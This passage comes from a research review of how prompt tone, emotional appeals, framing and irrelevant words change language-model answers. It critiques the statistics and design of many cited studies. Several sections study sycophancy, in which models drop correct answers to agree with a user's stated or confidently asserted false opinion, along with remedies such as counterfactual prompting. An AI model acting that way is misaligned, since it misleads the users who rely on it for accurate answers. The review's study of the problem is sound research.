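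The pattern also varied by language. In Japanese, GPT-3.5 did best at the second-rudest level, and in Chinese its second-worst results came with the politest wording.

### Two questions out of fifty

Dobariya and Kumar (2025) reported the opposite result in *Mind Your Tone*. They had ChatGPT generate 50 questions in subjects such as mathematics, science and history, and put each to GPT-4o in five tones, ten times per tone. Accuracy rose from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 81.4% for polite, 82.2% for neutral, 82.8% for rude and 84.8% for very rude ones. Their insults, such as "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?", were milder than the one Yin and colleagues used. Every prompt, including the rude ones, contained the instruction "Please answer this multiple-choice question."

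Four percentage points on 50 questions is two questions. If we treat the 50 as a random sample of possible questions, the standard error of one accuracy figure is

√(p(1 − p) / Q) = √(0.82 × 0.18 / 50) ≈ 5.4 percentage points

where p is the accuracy and Q is the number of questions. The difference between two such figures from separate sets of questions would have a standard error of about 7.7 points.

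That is too pessimistic here, because both tones used the same questions. A paired test ignores the questions that GPT-4o got right in both tones or wrong in both, and looks only at those where the result changed. If b questions are right only in the rude version and c only in the polite one, the difference is (b − c)/Q, with a standard error of

√(b + c − (b − c)²/Q) / Q

If exactly two questions changed, both in favour of rudeness, the standard error falls to 2.8 points, but the evidence is still very weak. McNemar's test treats each changed question as a coin toss, and two coins land the same way up half the time, so p = 0.5. For p to fall below 0.05, at least six questions would have to change, all in the same direction, which is a difference of 12 points.

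Dobariya and Kumar used a paired test and got p-values below 0.05 for eight of the ten pairs of tones. But they paired runs instead of questions, comparing the ten total scores in one tone with the ten in another. This tests whether the difference between two tones would recur if GPT-4o answered the same 50 questions with the same prefixes again. It probably would, because scores varied little between runs (80% to 82% for very polite prompts and 82% to 86% for very rude ones). Even with more runs, the test could not show that rudeness helps on other questions.

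Dobariya and Kumar (2026) put the same questions to GPT-4o again in February 2026. Their follow-up, *Mind Your Tone*, reports new averages of 82.2%, 81.8%, 80.4%, 80.6% and 82.6%, from very polite to very rude prompts. The earlier trend had disappeared. Very polite prompts now beat neutral ones (p = 0.02), reversing the first study's result (p = 0.002). OpenAI may have changed the model in between, but two significant results in opposite directions show that a test across runs is weak evidence about the effect of tone in general.

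### How many questions a test of tone needs

Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, used the same prefixes with 1,446 MMLU questions from six subjects. They gave GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout very polite, neutral and very rude versions of each question. They also ran each prompt ten times, but averaged the runs for each question and compared the tones question by question, so their confidence intervals reflect the number of questions.

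Only four of the study's 54 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about three. In three of the four, very rude prompts did worse than neutral ones, by 1.9 to 3.2 points, in philosophy and professional law. In the fourth, GPT-4o mini did 2.1 points worse in philosophy with very polite prompts than with neutral ones. Across all 36 comparisons that involved very rude prompts, those prompts did worse in 27, better in five and the same in four. These comparisons overlap, because each very rude score appears in two of them. A few of the published averages should also lie in the middle of their intervals but do not, although the four significant ones do. Rudeness may lower these models' scores by about a point, but the study does not establish that it does.

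The intervals make it possible to estimate how large a study should be. In philosophy, the difference between GPT-4o mini's neutral and very rude scores had a standard deviation of about 21 points from question to question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference of Δ points at the 5% level, an experimenter needs roughly

Q = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 21² / Δ²

questions. That is about 220 questions for a 4-point effect, 860 for 2 points and 3,500 for 1 point. The spread will differ between models and subjects, but fifty questions are clearly too few.

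*Prompting Science Report 1* (2025) compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question" on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, with 100 runs of each. According to Dobariya and Kumar, politeness sometimes raised performance and sometimes lowered it.

### The same benchmark with two sets of prompts

Dobariya and Kumar's follow-up, published in May 2026, also used 570 MMLU questions, ten from each subject, and added flattery and threats to the five tones. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, July 2026) reused the 570 questions with new prefixes. The table gives each study's average accuracy over ten runs, in per cent, with the May figure first.

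| Tone | GPT-4o | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 80.8 / 88.6 | 78.1 / 86.3 | 89.8 / 89.2 | 60.5 / 86.8 |
| Very polite | 81.0 / 88.5 | 80.3 / 86.3 | 90.0 / 88.5 | 72.6 / 86.5 |
| Polite | 81.0 / 88.7 | 81.1 / 86.2 | 89.9 / 89.0 | 73.0 / 87.7 |
| Neutral | 81.3 / 87.8 | 82.4 / 86.4 | 89.4 / 90.1 | 70.9 / 88.2 |
| Rude | 81.0 / 89.0 | 79.8 / 86.8 | 90.3 / 87.7 | 72.5 / 85.3 |
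| Very rude | 81.2 / 88.2 | 78.0 / 87.0 | 90.0 / 87.7 | 67.0 / 86.0 |
| Threatening | 79.3 / 88.7 | 71.2 / 86.9 | 90.7 / 88.6 | 64.2 / 87.0 |

Two models showed large effects in May. Threats lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy by 11 points compared with neutral prompts, and flattery lowered Flash Lite's by 10. Both differences are far too large to be explained by the choice of 570 questions. Flash Lite gave nearly the same answers in every run, so Dobariya and Kumar tested it question by question. The drops in its accuracy from flattery, threats and very rude prompts remained significant after a correction for multiple tests.

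In July these effects almost disappeared. GPT-5-nano did slightly better with threats than with neutral prompts, and flattery lowered Flash Lite's score by only 1.4 points. The July prompts had new prefixes, all about the same length, and a system prompt instructing the model to reason step by step, whereas the May prompts asked for just a letter. Written reasoning may help a model recover from an initial push towards a wrong option, but too much changed between the two studies to show this.

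The July differences between the best and worst tones were 0.8 to 3.0 points, and the estimate above suggests that a test of 570 questions can reliably detect only differences of about 2.5 points or more. Flash Lite had the largest gap, with neutral prompts ahead of rude ones by 17 questions. Kumar and Dobariya report that 25 questions were right only with the neutral prefix, so about 8 were right only with the rude one. McNemar's test gives p ≈ 0.005 for that split. But neutral and rude were the best and worst of seven tones, and correcting for the 21 possible pairs raises p to about 0.1.

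### Tone and the length of the answer

Kumar and Dobariya were mainly interested in reply length, because providers charge for each token a model produces. Average length varied much more than accuracy. The shortest average reply was 13% shorter than the longest for GPT-5-nano, 23% shorter for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 44% shorter for Flash Lite. GPT-4o used 223 tokens after the rude prefix and 286 after the very polite one.

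However, the prefixes also differed in their instructions. The rude one told the model not to "give any extra text", the very rude one asked for an answer "without any useless commentary", the neutral one asked for a single letter, and the threat demanded an instant answer. A model that replied briefly may simply have been following these instructions. The flattering, very polite and polite prefixes asked for neither speed nor brevity, and the average lengths of the replies to them differed by about 5% or less in every model except Flash Lite. Of the three, the polite prefix drew the longest replies from Flash Lite, and it had asked the model to evaluate the question carefully. Every hostile prefix in the study asked for speed or brevity, so its results don't show how much hostility alone affects length.

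Other studies disagree on whether less polite prompts make responses longer or shorter. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found that responses to impolite prompts were over 14 tokens longer on average. When Yin and colleagues asked for summaries of English news articles, the summaries became shorter as politeness fell, but those from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 became longer again at the rudest level. Scores for how well the summaries matched a reference stayed stable, so the change was mostly in how the summaries were written.

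### Sarcasm and rated quality

Some studies rate responses instead of checking them against an answer key. *Impact of User Tonalities on Coding AI Model Performance and Behavior* (Jagannathan and Mirchandani, 2026) tested programming requests in five tones on models including Claude Opus 4.6, Qwen 3.5 and CodeGemma. Neutral prompts had the highest average correctness rating, 5.88 on a scale from 1 to 10. Sarcasm lowered the rating by 9.0%, politeness by 4.7% and threats by 1.5%. Sarcasm also raised rated sycophancy by 82.5% and politeness by 36.4%, while threats raised defensiveness by 52.9%.

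These percentages are relative changes in ratings, and they sound larger than they are. A 9.0% drop from 5.88 is about half a point on the ten-point scale, and the 1.5% drop for threats is less than a tenth of a point. These two figures don't measure how many more programs failed. The 82.5% rise is harder to interpret because the abstract gives no starting level. A rise from 1.2 to 2.2 and a rise from 4 to 7.3 are both about 83%.

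The abstract also doesn't say who or what assigned the ratings, or how many tasks they covered. Tests check only the code, but a rater who sees a sarcastic exchange may mark the same program down because of the apologies around it. An apology to an annoyed user may also look like sycophancy even if the model concedes nothing about the code. (Most research on sycophancy varies the belief a user states, not the user's tone.) Without the number of tasks, readers can't tell whether half a point is more than noise.

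Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, collected 22,500 replies from five models in English, Hindi and Spanish, and found that polite prompts improved average quality by up to 11%. The best style was courteous or direct in English, deferential in Hindi and assertive in Spanish. Their quality score combined eight measures, including clarity, depth, readability and toxicity, but not correctness. A model that replied rudely to a rude prompt would lose marks for toxicity even if its facts were right, so these results don't contradict the small effects of tone found on exam questions.

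### Threats, tips and emotional appeals

The idea that emotional pressure improves answers became popular with *Large Language Models Understand and Can be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023). Its technique, EmotionPrompt, adds an emotional appeal to an ordinary task. A 2024 paper on "NegativePrompt" made a similar claim for negative emotional sentences. Users also tried offering money. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) found that ChatGPT and Llama 2 were less accurate when offered a $1,000 tip than when offered less, although the smallest Llama 2 model did best with some form of tipping.

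Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, tested emotional sentences more systematically. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a short first-person sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise, which the experimenters put before the question. They used six benchmarks covering mathematics, medicine, reading and social situations, and three main models: Qwen3 (14 billion parameters), Llama 3.3 (70 billion) and DeepSeek-V3.2. Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. The changes were larger on questions about social situations, but the same emotion could raise one model's accuracy and lower another's.

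Stronger wording made little difference. On medical questions, "I am extremely angry" had about the same effect as "I am angry". Sentences written by people gave similar results to those written by GPT-4o, although this check covered only 219 questions and one model.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they found that placing an emotional sentence before the problem changed accuracy by between −1.8 and +0.5 points across four models and six emotions. When they also paraphrased the problem, accuracy fell by between 1.3 and 7.8 points, possibly because some paraphrases made the problem less clear or changed it slightly. A study that rewrites whole questions in an emotional style could therefore mistake the effect of the paraphrase for an effect of emotion.

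Zhao and colleagues argue that emotion still carries a usable signal. They trained a small network on records of which emotions had led to right answers, then used it to choose one of the six emotions for each new question. Across five benchmarks, this method matched or beat the average score from using each emotion on every question. But that average is easy to beat. Always using the emotion that did best in training might beat it too, without matching emotions to questions.

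### Proposed explanations

Yin and colleagues suggest that models mirror people, who cooperate less when someone is rude to them. On the mixture account, this would mean that insults in the training text tend to precede worse answers, so a base model should also answer worse after an insult. They tested the base version of Llama 2, and its accuracy fell from 54.7% with the politest prompt to 51.2% with the rudest. The chat version's accuracy fell more than seven times as much. This suggests that post-training caused most of the sensitivity, though Yin and colleagues had to adapt the prompts for the base model. If refusals account for much of the chat version's fall, it had learned to decline insulting requests and was not necessarily worse at answering them.

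Dobariya and Kumar mention perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a text. Earlier research suggests that models do better with low-perplexity prompts, but Dobariya and Kumar did not measure the perplexity of their prefixes. They also mention prompt length, but the July study kept the prefixes between 18 and 25 words, so length is unlikely to explain the small remaining differences in accuracy.

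In the follow-up, Dobariya and Kumar propose that tone changes how much reasoning a model does. They suggest that a threat makes Gemini 2.5 Flash reason more, while GPT-5-nano treats it as a possible attack and uses its reasoning for safety checks. They call this explanation speculative. Their direct evidence is that Flash Lite's response times varied by up to 40% across tones, which could have other causes. The July study is a rough test of the proposal because it switched off the Gemini models' hidden reasoning. Threats then no longer helped Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the proposal predicts, but the prefixes had also changed. GPT-5-nano's accuracy did not fall under the new threat, which makes it less likely that threats in general trigger safety checks that lower accuracy.

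A simpler possibility is that the prefixes give different instructions. "Answer it immediately" is rude, but it also tells the model to hurry. Kumar and Dobariya examined the 25 questions that Flash Lite got right only with the neutral prefix. They found that in about 20 of them, the rude prefix had led the model to a plausible wrong option, often through a shortcut in its reasoning, as one would expect from a model told to be quick. Very polite wording can instead hide the request, as the formal messages to email agents did. An experimenter could separate tone from instructions by writing polite and rude versions of both "answer briefly" and "work carefully", with several wordings of each.

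## How the framing of a question or claim changes the answer

A prompt can reveal what the user already believes, as when someone asks for confirmation instead of information. It can also describe the same options in different terms, such as lives saved instead of lives lost. Both are matters of framing, but researchers study them for different reasons. Work on stated beliefs asks whether models are sycophantic, and work on equivalent descriptions asks whether they share a well-known human bias. (A metaphor also frames its subject, but it brings in a comparison as well.)

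### One claim in four wordings

Take the false claim that Venus is the closest planet to the Sun. A user could put it to a model in at least four ways:

- as a neutral question: "Is Venus the closest planet to the Sun?"
- as a tag question: "Venus is the closest planet to the Sun, right?"
- as a hesitant opinion: "I think Venus might be the closest planet to the Sun, but I'm not sure."
- as a confident first-person assertion: "I'm certain that Venus is the closest planet to the Sun."

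A user's wording can change a model's answer even when the facts stay the same. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ask Don't Tell*, using controlled experiments at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Models were substantially more sycophantic when the user's message was not a question, and sycophancy rose steadily with the certainty the user expressed. A belief stated in the first person ("I believe ...") also had more effect than the same belief described from outside. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) similarly reports that first-person statements swayed models more than third-person ones.

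These results suggest that turning the user's assertion into a question before the model answers could reduce sycophancy. Dubois and colleagues found that this worked more reliably than telling the model not to be sycophantic. But the rewriting adds a step to every request, and it removes the user's opinion even when that opinion is right and would have helped.

Requests for personal advice show a related pattern. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) tested nine open-weight models by putting different opening lines before the same social situation. Lines that asked for reassurance or expressed distress often made the models more likely to side with the user, while an instruction to judge independently tended to make them less likely to. How often a model sided with the user under neutral wording poorly predicted how much the opening line changed its answers. Some models sided with the user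 under nearly every wording, so framing had little effect on them.

### Tag questions

A tag question falls between a question and an assertion, so it might draw a moderate amount of extra agreement. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested this with 20 personal decisions, such as whether to call a cat Luna or Willow. The July 2026 version covered 45 models and the October version 106. Each model had to answer each prompt four times, using only "yes" or "no". Parikh asked about both options of every decision so that a model's preference for one would cancel out. Neither option is wrong, so the results concern how models choose between valid answers.

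The table gives the average percentage of "yes" replies to three versions of the neutral question and to their matching tag questions.

| Neutral question | Neutral | "..., right?" | "..., maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48 | 41 | 68 |
| The same, after naming both options | 31 | 29 | 59 |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71 | 54 | 75 |

The hesitant tag drew more agreement than the confident one in all three versions and in nearly every model. Only one of two names can be the better choice, so a consistent model would say "yes" to at most half of the prompts in the first two rows. With "maybe?", the average was well above half, so the models often agreed that Luna was the better choice and, in a separate conversation, that Willow was. They may have taken the question to be whether Luna *might* be better, which can be true of both names. That reading matters less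 for "I should go with Luna, maybe?", where the gap between the tags was still 21 points.

Parikh also tried "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", which states a firm preference without a tag. It raised agreement over the neutral question by 24 points on average, and in 105 of the 106 models, including those that resisted "right?". The models therefore seem to respond to particular constructions rather than to how strongly the user holds the view, so their resistance to "right?" need not contradict the finding that sycophancy rises with certainty.

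Parikh's results also show how much the measured effect of a leading question depends on the neutral question it is compared with. Compared with "Is Luna the better choice?", the confident tag significantly lowered agreement in 35 models and raised it in 8. Compared with a question that named both options, the tag lowered agreement in 14 and raised it in 12. Compared with "Should I go with Luna?", it lowered agreement in 81 and raised it in none. A researcher who used only one of these baselines could report that models resist leading questions, or that on average they hardly react to them. The same problem affects the remedy of rewriting assertions as questions, because the rewriter has to choose a question, and agreement ranged from 31% to 71% across these three.

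With the first baseline, older models tended to agree more after "right?" and newer ones less. The effect went from +4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to −28 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and from +7 for Claude 3 Haiku to −39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. When Parikh replaced "yes" and "no" with letters, much of the older models' extra agreement disappeared, so it came partly from a bias toward saying "yes". The newer models' lower agreement remained. The trend was weaker when the prompt named both options, and absent for "Should I go with Luna?"

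Post-training probably causes the gap between the tags. Parikh tested four open training pipelines and found no detectable gap in any base model, but a gap of 10 to 28 points at the end of each pipeline. The mixture of sources in the original training text doesn't easily explain this. None of the four pipelines produced the newer commercial models' resistance to "right?", so the origin of that resistance is unknown.

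### Confidence, source and "we"

Parikh's decisions have no right answer, but in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) used about 42,600 factual questions with short, checkable answers. They asked 14 open-weight models each question on its own, with a correct opinion added, and with an incorrect opinion added, and they phrased the opinions in 21 ways. Some phrasings varied how confident the user sounded ("I am very sure that the answer is ..."). Others attributed the opinion to a friend, an expert, an article or ChatGPT, or described the user as an expert or as the person who would evaluate the reply.

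Every model was more accurate when the prompt included a correct opinion than when it included none, and less accurate when the opinion was incorrect. The user's confidence and the source of the opinion made a clear difference. Opinions the user was "not very sure" about had the least influence, whether right or wrong. Attributing an incorrect opinion to an expert in the area lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points compared with giving no opinion.

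The user's standing had little effect on accuracy, which varied by at most 2 points within each set of phrasings about expertise, hierarchy or social pressure. Each prompt also stated an opinion, which moved the answers by a similar amount whether the user claimed to be an expert or denied it. Earlier studies found stronger effects of authority, and Seo and colleagues suggest that this is partly because those studies included questions open to dispute.

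The largest effect came from using "we" to present an incorrect opinion as shared by the user and the model, which lowered accuracy by 29 points, to 28%. However, the prompt then asked "What do we think the answer is?", so repeating the stated opinion was a reasonable reply. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may have changed the task. The figure is therefore weak evidence that a sense of shared identity makes models sycophantic.

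Some of the counted errors may not be errors. Seo and colleagues note that the supposedly incorrect opinion sometimes names a broader or narrower category than the correct answer. For example, one of the questions on which models most often switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one was what sort of creature a water moccasin is, and a water moccasin is a snake, a viper and a reptile.

### Why the rate of changed answers is not enough

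Many studies of sycophancy report how often a model changes its answer after the user gives an opinion. That figure does not show whether the new answer is better. Seo and colleagues separate four cases, based on whether the model was right without the opinion and whether the opinion was right. The rates below are averages over nine topics.

| Answer without an opinion | Opinion | Change measured | Rate |
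|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Incorrect | Becomes wrong (sycophancy rate) | 19.5% |
| Right | Correct | Becomes wrong (regression rate) | 4.5% |
| Wrong | Correct | Becomes right (correction rate) | 52.8% |
| Wrong | Incorrect | Becomes right (self-correction rate) | 9.6% |

Suppose a model with these rates gets 570 of 1,000 questions right on its own, which is close to the average accuracy in the study. If users offer correct opinions, it loses about 26 right answers and gains 227, so 253 answers change between right and wrong and accuracy rises to 77%. If they offer incorrect opinions, it loses 111 and gains 41, so 152 answers change and accuracy falls to 50%. If we judged the model only by the number of changed answers, it would look worse when the opinions helped.

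The separate rates also show that larger models were less likely to abandon a right answer for a user's incorrect opinion, but no better at correcting their own mistakes when the user's opinion was also wrong. Most of the improvement came between 1 and 10 billion parameters.

A remedy that makes a model ignore every opinion would lower both the sycophancy rate and the correction rate. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) raises this concern and argues that remedies for sycophancy should preserve a model's ability to change its mind for good reasons. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) tried to preserve this ability by retraining models with separate rewards, including one for resisting pressure and one for following the evidence. The training reduced sycophancy by up to 17 points on an existing test in which the prompt suggests an answer.

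Altering a model's activations to suppress agreement with the user can also make it agree less with correct claims. In an experiment in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with the user on 93% of the sycophancy items when the prompt set up a chat between friends, and on 5% under neutral wording. An activation adjustment derived from the friendly prompts lowered the model's agreement with correct factual claims from 100% to 70% under neutral wording.

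### SWAY and counterfactual prompting

Many questions that people bring to a model have no agreed answer, so no one can sort the changes into right and wrong. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measure sycophancy on such questions by nudging the model in both directions. They choose one possible answer as the reference, for example "yes", and add to the same question either a sentence that suggests "yes" or one that suggests "no". The score is

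S = log₁₀ [(P(yes | nudge towards yes) + τ) / (P(yes | nudge towards no) + τ)]

Each P is the share of questions to which the model answers "yes" after that nudge, and τ is a constant (0.000001) that prevents division by zero. If a model answers "yes" to 80% of the questions after the positive nudge and 40% after the negative one, S is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3. A score of 0 means the direction of the nudge made no difference overall, and a negative score means the model tended to go against the nudge. The two prompts differ only in the suggestion, so S can be computed without a neutral baseline or an LLM judge.

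The score has drawbacks as a measure of how much nudging changes the answers. It depends on which answer is the reference. If nudging changes the share of "yes" from 60% to 90%, S is 0.18 with "yes" as the reference and 0.60 with "no". Scores also become very large when a model never gives the reference answer after the negative nudge. The highest score in the study, 5.97 for Mistral Large 3, is possible only if one share was about 93% and the other exactly zero. A single contrary reply among the 500 questions would have lowered it to about 2.7.

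Bhalla and Gligorić tested six models on moral disputes from an online forum, comparisons of two written answers and debate questions. Nudges raised the share of the reference answer in most cases, and the effect generally grew with the certainty of the nudge. Nudges phrased as commands had the most consistent effect. On the moral disputes, nudges multiplied the share of the reference answer by an average of roughly 3.3 for Mistral Large 3 (a score of 0.52) and 1.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.13). On debate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the reference answer less often when the user sounded certain (an average score of −0.35).

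Bhalla and Gligorić then compared two remedies on the debate questions. Telling the model not to be sycophantic only partly helped some models and made others, including Llama 4 Scout, more sycophantic. The other remedy, counterfactual prompting, had the model work through five steps, including what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite and if it ignored the user's assumption. When the nudges were confident, this lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.40 to 0.02 and Llama 4 Scout's from 0.56 to 0.06. They also report that the models still responded to genuine evidence.

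The method adds ten worked examples to every prompt and requires the model to write out its steps. It also made Claude Haiku go against the user even more, with a score of −0.37 at the highest level of certainty. The plain instruction it was compared with allowed only a one-word reply, so some of the gain may come from letting the model reason at all rather than from having it consider the opposite suggestion. A prompt that allowed five steps of ordinary reasoning would separate the two effects.

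### Lives saved and lives lost

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the standard experiment on equivalent descriptions in 1981. They asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and a gamble with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

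The two groups faced the same choice, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. All the options have the same expected number of survivors, 200. Yet 72% of the first group chose the certain outcome, compared with 22% of the second. Kahneman and Tversky explain this by arguing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains but accept it when choosing between losses.

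In 2022, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz reported in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* that GPT-3 showed a framing effect. The result was an early sign that language models could reproduce human biases, but it was hard to interpret. The problems and the usual human answers appear in many textbooks and articles, so GPT-3 could have learned those answers without weighing gains and losses as people do.

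### A vote with two descriptions

Framing had a much larger effect in a different task, a vote. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models to vote for A or B, where voting for B is fatal if too few others do the same. One prompt described the consequences for the individual voter, and the other described what would happen to each group of voters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times. The models chose B in 4.3% of replies to the individual wording and 68.8% to the group wording.

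Wang and Zhang call the two prompts logically equivalent, but the table they give as proof includes outcomes missing from the prompts. The following table shows only what is explicit in each prompt.

| Situation | Individual wording | Group wording |
|---|---|---|
| Voted A, most people vote A | Survives | Not stated |
| Voted A, most people vote B | Survives | Survives |
| Voted B, most people vote A | Dies | Dies |
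| Voted B, most people vote B | Not stated | Survives |
| Voted A, exactly half vote B | Survives | Not stated |
| Voted B, exactly half vote B | Not stated | Not stated |

Only the individual wording states that anyone who votes A will survive. A reader of the group wording has to infer this because it mentions deaths only among B voters. The individual wording also states that every living human must vote, while the group wording does not specify who is voting. Only the group wording states that everyone survives if most people vote B. A reader who makes the natural inferences will arrive at nearly the same rules from both prompts, except in the case of an exact tie. But because the prompts differ in the information they state as well as in emphasis, the 64.5-point gap is not a clean measure of framing. Adding "If you choose A, you will survive" to the group wording would be a simple way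 to test how much leaving out that statement matters.

Wang and Zhang used a temperature of 0.1, which also exaggerates the gap. For a one-token answer, this turns a 60% chance of B at temperature 1 into about 98%, and a 40% chance into about 2%, so a moderate shift can look like a complete reversal. For the same reason, the 20 replies from each model are mostly repetitions, so the study is better seen as 82 models, many of them closely related, answering one pair of prompts.

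The size of the shift varied between models. Mistral's models went from 0% to 100% of votes for B, while DeepSeek's went only from 25% to 35%, which was not a statistically significant change. With the individual wording, models that showed written reasoning voted for B in 0.3% of replies, compared with 5.4% for the others. With the group wording, the figures were 25.4% and 81.1%. Reasoning may help a model work out that A is always safe, but the two groups contained largely different models, so something else about them could explain the difference.

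### Naming the experiment

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested whether models show the gain-and-loss effect because they have learned about the experiment. Bose gave gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the textbook disease problem and an invented problem with the same structure. Bose presented each problem either as a routine task or with a system prompt that named the effect, and ran about 160 trials of each combination.

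The measure is the share of replies that chose the certain option under the gain wording, minus the share under the loss wording. By this measure, the effect in people is about 0.50.

| Problem | Effect not named | Effect named |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook disease problem | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Invented problem | 0.02 | 0.79 |

When the prompt did not name the framing effect, gpt-oss-120B almost always chose the certain option, whether the options were worded as gains or losses. When the prompt did name it, the model chose the certain option in 99% of replies to the gain version of the disease problem but only 38% of replies to the loss version. A researcher who mentioned framing in the instructions would have concluded that the model has a slightly stronger framing bias than people do.

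The effect was larger for the invented problem, so the model was probably not just repeating the published percentages. Bose suggests that the model may have learned the general pattern that framing experiments are supposed to produce, and reproduced it on request. It may also have treated the name of the effect as an instruction. Naming a different effect in the prompt would help separate these explanations, but Bose has not run that test. The study used only one textbook problem and one invented problem, and it tested this effect on only one model.

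Other effects in the same study followed different patterns. When several scripted participants gave an obviously wrong answer, gpt-oss-120B never agreed with them in the unlabelled textbook version, but did so in 83% of trials when the prompt named the experiment. Naming the experiment made no difference to two Llama models. The tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent did not appear under any wording.

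These results weaken the claim that models share human biases, because the same pattern of answers can have different causes. People show the framing effect without being told about it, but gpt-oss-120B showed it only when the prompt named it. To attribute the bias to a model, a researcher would need to find the effect in several problems that don't name it and that the model is unlikely to have seen. Wording can still matter. The voting prompts changed most models' answers without naming any psychological effect, although the cause may have been what the prompts left out.

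### Framing and stereotypes

Changes of framing can also affect measurements of bias against groups of people. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, call the difference framing disparity:

FD = Bias(positive wordings) − Bias(negative wordings)

They used BBQ, a benchmark that describes two people from different groups and then asks, for example, which of them behaved badly. In the questions they chose, the description does not contain the answer, so the right reply is always "Unknown". The bias score is positive when a model's wrong answers tend to follow the stereotype and negative when they tend to go against it.

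In eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, bias was on average twice as large with negative questions as with positive ones. For disability, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) scored −13.3 with positive questions and 28.1 with negative ones. These scores average about 7, which would look like only a mild bias. On a separate test of harmful replies, positive wordings led to more harmful replies, perhaps because they make a stereotype harder to recognise.

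Some of these pairs are opposites or near-opposites and do not mean the same thing. Lim and colleagues give the example of the stereotypes that men are more rational than women and that women are more emotional than men. Someone could believe either without the other, so a model that treats them differently may be responding to a difference in content.

Their remedy, DeFrame, has the model answer the question, rewrite it with the opposite framing, derive a guideline for answering both versions fairly, and revise its first answer. On BBQ, DeFrame reduced framing disparity by 92% and the bias score by 93% on average. It takes four calls to the model per question instead of one.

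The rewritten question may account for only a small part of the gain. For Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), asking the model to revise its answer reduced the disparity for disability from 12.3 to 2.1 points, and the full method reduced it to 0.2. For race, the disparity fell from 6.0 to 1.0 with revision alone and to 0.8 with the full method. For gender, however, revision alone increased the disparity from 3.9 to 5.1, while the full method reduced it to 2.5. On the test of harmful replies, the full method reduced the disparity from 3.1 to 1.7 points, much less than on BBQ. The BBQ results may also overstate the method's benefit, because a model that answered "Unknown" to everything would get a perfect score on these questions. Questions whose descriptions do contain the answer would show whether DeFrame makes models too reluctant to give it.

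## Irrelevant words in the prompt that show up in the answer

Even a word that has no bearing on the question may influence the answer. When GPT-4o had to complete "He likes yellow. He works as a", it wrote "school bus driver". Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, named this semantic leakage: the undue influence of an irrelevant word in the prompt on the meaning of the answer. In their other examples, a man who likes koalas has eucalyptus leaves as his favourite food, and a woman who "got cold feet" before speaking stays at home the next day with a hurt ankle. (Metaphors also bring in words from another subject, but the writer means them to matter.)

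### The leak rate

Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 prompts that contain such a concept, usually an animal, a colour, an occupation or a name. Each has a control prompt without the concept. For "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", the control is just "His favorite food is". A separate program then measures how similar in meaning each answer is to the concept, and the pair scores

- 1 if the answer to the test prompt is closer to the concept than the control answer is
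- 0 if the control answer is closer
- 0.5 if they are equally close.

The leak rate is the average score as a percentage. If the concept has no effect, the two answers are equally likely to be closer to it, so the rate is 50%.

Suppose a model answers "eucalyptus leaves" when the prompt mentions koalas and "pizza" when it doesn't. Eucalyptus is closer in meaning to koalas, so the pair scores 1. A leak rate of 75% can mean that only half of the answers leak, because the other half would score 1 half the time by chance (0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%). The score also doesn't measure how much closer an answer is, so a faint resemblance counts as much as a strong one.

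Gonen and colleagues tested three GPT models and ten Llama models, with ten answers per prompt at each of four temperatures. All 13 models leaked. The leak rates were 67% to 78% when similarity was measured with BERTScore, 61% to 72% with SentenceBERT, and 73% to 86% with OpenAI's embeddings. With 109 prompts, the standard error of a rate can be almost 5 percentage points, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the overall effect, but many of the gaps between models are too small to rank them. The Llama chat models generally leaked more than their base versions, which Gonen and colleagues suggest may be because post-training rewards less generic answers.

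Two native English speakers who did not know the purpose of the study also judged which answer was more related to the concept, or whether neither was. Their judgements confirmed the effect for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 (70 billion parameters), but with a somewhat lower leak rate of 66.7%, compared with 71% to 77% from the automatic methods. The two people agreed well with each other (rank correlation 0.68) but only moderately with BERTScore (0.39).

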